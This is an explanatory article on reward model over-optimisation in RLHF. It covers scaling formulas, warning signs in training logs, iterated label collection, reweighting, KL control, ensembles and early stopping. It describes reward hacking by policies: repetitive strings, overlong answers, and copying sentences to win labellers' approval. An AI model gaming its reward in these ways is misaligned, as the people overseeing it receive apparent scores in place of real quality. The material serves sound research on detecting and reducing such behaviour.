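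Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount does no harm, because the order stays correct. It also cites work on best-of-N sampling and similar methods, where true reward could improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

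### Signs in a training log

The reward and the KL divergence also rise in a successful run, so detecting over-optimisation also requires fresh human judgments. During training, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two responses from the reference model and two from the current policy. If the policy were no better than the reference model, its responses would win half the time. The team added these judgments to the reward model's training data, so the check used few extra labels. The clearest warning of over-optimisation is a win rate that levels off while the reward keeps rising.

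The length and variety of a policy's responses are easier to track. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty in an experiment with a sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy continued unrelated passages with almost the same string of words, including "easily easily easily". A program can detect this by counting phrases that recur across prompts.

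Correcting one symptom of over-optimisation, such as excessive length, may not remove its cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and related methods, found that a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A run can also go wrong while the text stays fluent. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy kept writing natural sentences, but they were all sexually explicit, the kind of text labellers had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run that is going wrong.

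### The curves from 2022

Measuring over-optimisation with human judgements takes many labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold model's score for the policy's responses.

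Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-N gain = d(a − b × d)

PPO gain = d(a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast over-optimisation reduces it. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gain under PPO is 1.00 at a divergence of 1 and 1.45 at 4. It peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20, drops to 0.79 at 100 and reaches zero at 148. For any positive coefficients, the gain in the PPO formula returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

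Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions for larger samples of up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes through the same data gave no higher gold score than one. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

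PPO reached a given gain at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N sampling did, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up measures how far a reward model departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has similar overoptimization curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the formula used for PPO also fits win rates judged by GPT-4 for DPO and related methods.

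### Measurements on newer models

The 2022 study didn't find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and prove a limit on the average gain:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

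K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given response is a suitable answer to the current prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so the limit stays at 3.9 standard deviations for any K above 7.6. A million comparisons raise the limit to only 4.5 standard deviations.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a line in M explained 57.1%. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. For the two larger models with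 noise-free labels, √ln M did better in the tests.

Each tenfold increase in data brought a modest gain, whichever of these logarithmic forms is right. The team increased the data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore show the value of new prompts with their labels, and more labels on the same prompts could be worth less.

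Aouad and colleagues also tested the ideal KL-penalised policy by reweighting sampled responses, and got much the same result. They left PPO training and human labels for future work.

A reward model with better validation results can still fail when the policy moves beyond its data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before judging beat answer-only ones on validation tasks, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when the reward models were used to train policies.

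### New rankings from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to have people rank the current policy's responses and then retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout PPO. If they began with N₀ labels and planned to end with N, the number they required by a fraction x of the run was:

labels = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − x)²)

The schedule called for 75% of the additional labels by the halfway point of the run. The team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time after the same number of new labels, so about three-quarters of the retrainings fell in the first half. Each retraining started from the reference model with a new output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. PPO paused if labels were late.

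The table compares policies trained this way with policies whose reward model was trained only on the reference model's responses. Both policies in each pair used the same number of labels, 60,000 for summaries and 5,000 for the style tasks.

| Task | Labellers preferred continuing collection | Labellers preferred initial data only |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 65% | 35% |
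| Positive continuations | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 52% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts instead of 64%. Either figure favours continuing to collect labels, but results varied a lot between training runs. On the same posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by chance. The benefit is more believable because it appeared in both summary tasks, but establishing its size would require repeated runs.

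New labels can't correct a mistake that labellers keep making. The policies trained with continuing label collection copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers chose these policies' summaries over human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, and chose the first three sentences of the source over the policies' summaries in 55% and 60%, as one would expect if some labellers checked mainly for copying. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, though. 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained no unsupported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model.

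Collecting labels throughout training was also difficult. A bug in labelling, reward-model training or PPO could stop all three, and by the time quality checks identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while PPO runs.

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of such rounds. Splitting the distance d equally among k rounds would increase the final gain by b × d × ln k. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.79 to 4.28. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The team tested neither assumption.

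Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label responses to 1,000 prompts per round. Over-optimisation decreased each round but hadn't disappeared after the fourth, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third. Training the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample, though it takes more compute each round. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models at most 160 million, so the best number of rounds could differ for a large model.

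### Reusing old labels

Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. A pair's weight is the probability that the current policy would write both responses, divided by the same probability for the original policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the weight is 1.5. They train the reward model on the weighted loss and repeat the process after a set number of policy updates.

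Weights for long responses can become extreme. If the policy has become 148 times as likely to write each of two responses (a log-ratio of 5), their pair gets a weight of about 22,000 and could outweigh the rest of the data. Raising every weight to a power below 1 reduces this problem but makes the correction less exact. For example, a power of 0.1 would reduce the weight of 22,000 to about 2.7.

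In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on summaries and chatbot responses, the method did significantly better than ordinary PPO and DPO. But weighting can't supply judgments about a kind of response nobody labelled, so if the policy finds a new way to get high scores, the old data may contain nothing to correct it.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO and reports faster training and higher true reward than with a fixed reward model.

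### Controlling the KL divergence

With a fixed penalty coefficient, two runs that differ only in their random seed can end at quite different distances from the reference model. To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 and the divergence is 9. The error is 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.2, so the program uses 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double after 35 adjustments. At a divergence of 5.4, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. The team set targets of 6 for descriptive continuations and 10 for positive ones, but used a fixed β for summaries.

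The controller holds the policy near a chosen distance but doesn't determine which distance is safe. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given distance but didn't change the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the divergence target grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is at best a starting point for PPO, because PPO diverges more than the methods they tested.

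### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If reward models trained with different seeds give a response widely different scores, those scores are probably unreliable. A team can train the policy on the average of the models' scores or, more cautiously, on the lowest. Both options require running every reward model on every response. A team can avoid this by averaging the models' weights into one network.

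Banerjee and colleagues use the disagreement to set the KL penalty separately for each response:

reward = average score − variance of the scores × log-ratio

At a log-ratio of 2, the deduction is 2 if the variance is 1 and 8 if the variance is 4. The policy can therefore move freely towards responses on which the models agree. In 80 training runs per method, far fewer policies trained with this deduction than with ordinary PPO ended up worse than the original GPT-2. The method made results more consistent, but the difference in average score was not statistically significant.

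Some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall. In the algorithm as printed, ordinary PPO multiplies the log-ratio by 1. The ten scores in Banerjee and Gopalan's earlier experiment typically had a variance of 3 to 4. If that also held here, the penalty on a typical response was three to four times as large for the cautious policies. A comparison with ordinary PPO at that higher penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from the penalty's overall size.

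The paper also gives a formula for the best policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(score / (β × variance)). The formula is wrong when the variance differs between responses, because adding a constant to every score would then change the policy it gives but not which policy is best. The experiments used the penalty itself, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

Reward models can also all make the same error. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, ten models may all give a rambling answer a high score, and the variance of their scores would be low. Banerjee and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assuming that the average error is zero for every response.

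### Stopping early

A team can save copies of the policy during training and keep the one whose responses people like best. This needs no change to PPO, but finding the best copy takes many human judgments. With 400 comparisons between two copies, the margin of error on the win rate is about 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues' curves support stopping at the peak of the gold score. They could compute that score at any moment, which a team that relies on human judgments can't do. The peak also moves with the size of the reward model and the amount of data, so a stopping point from one project may be too early or too late for the next. Even the policy saved at the peak has already learned some of the reward model's errors. In the example with three responses, the policy with the highest quality in the table still writes the worst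 response more than four times as often as the reference model does.
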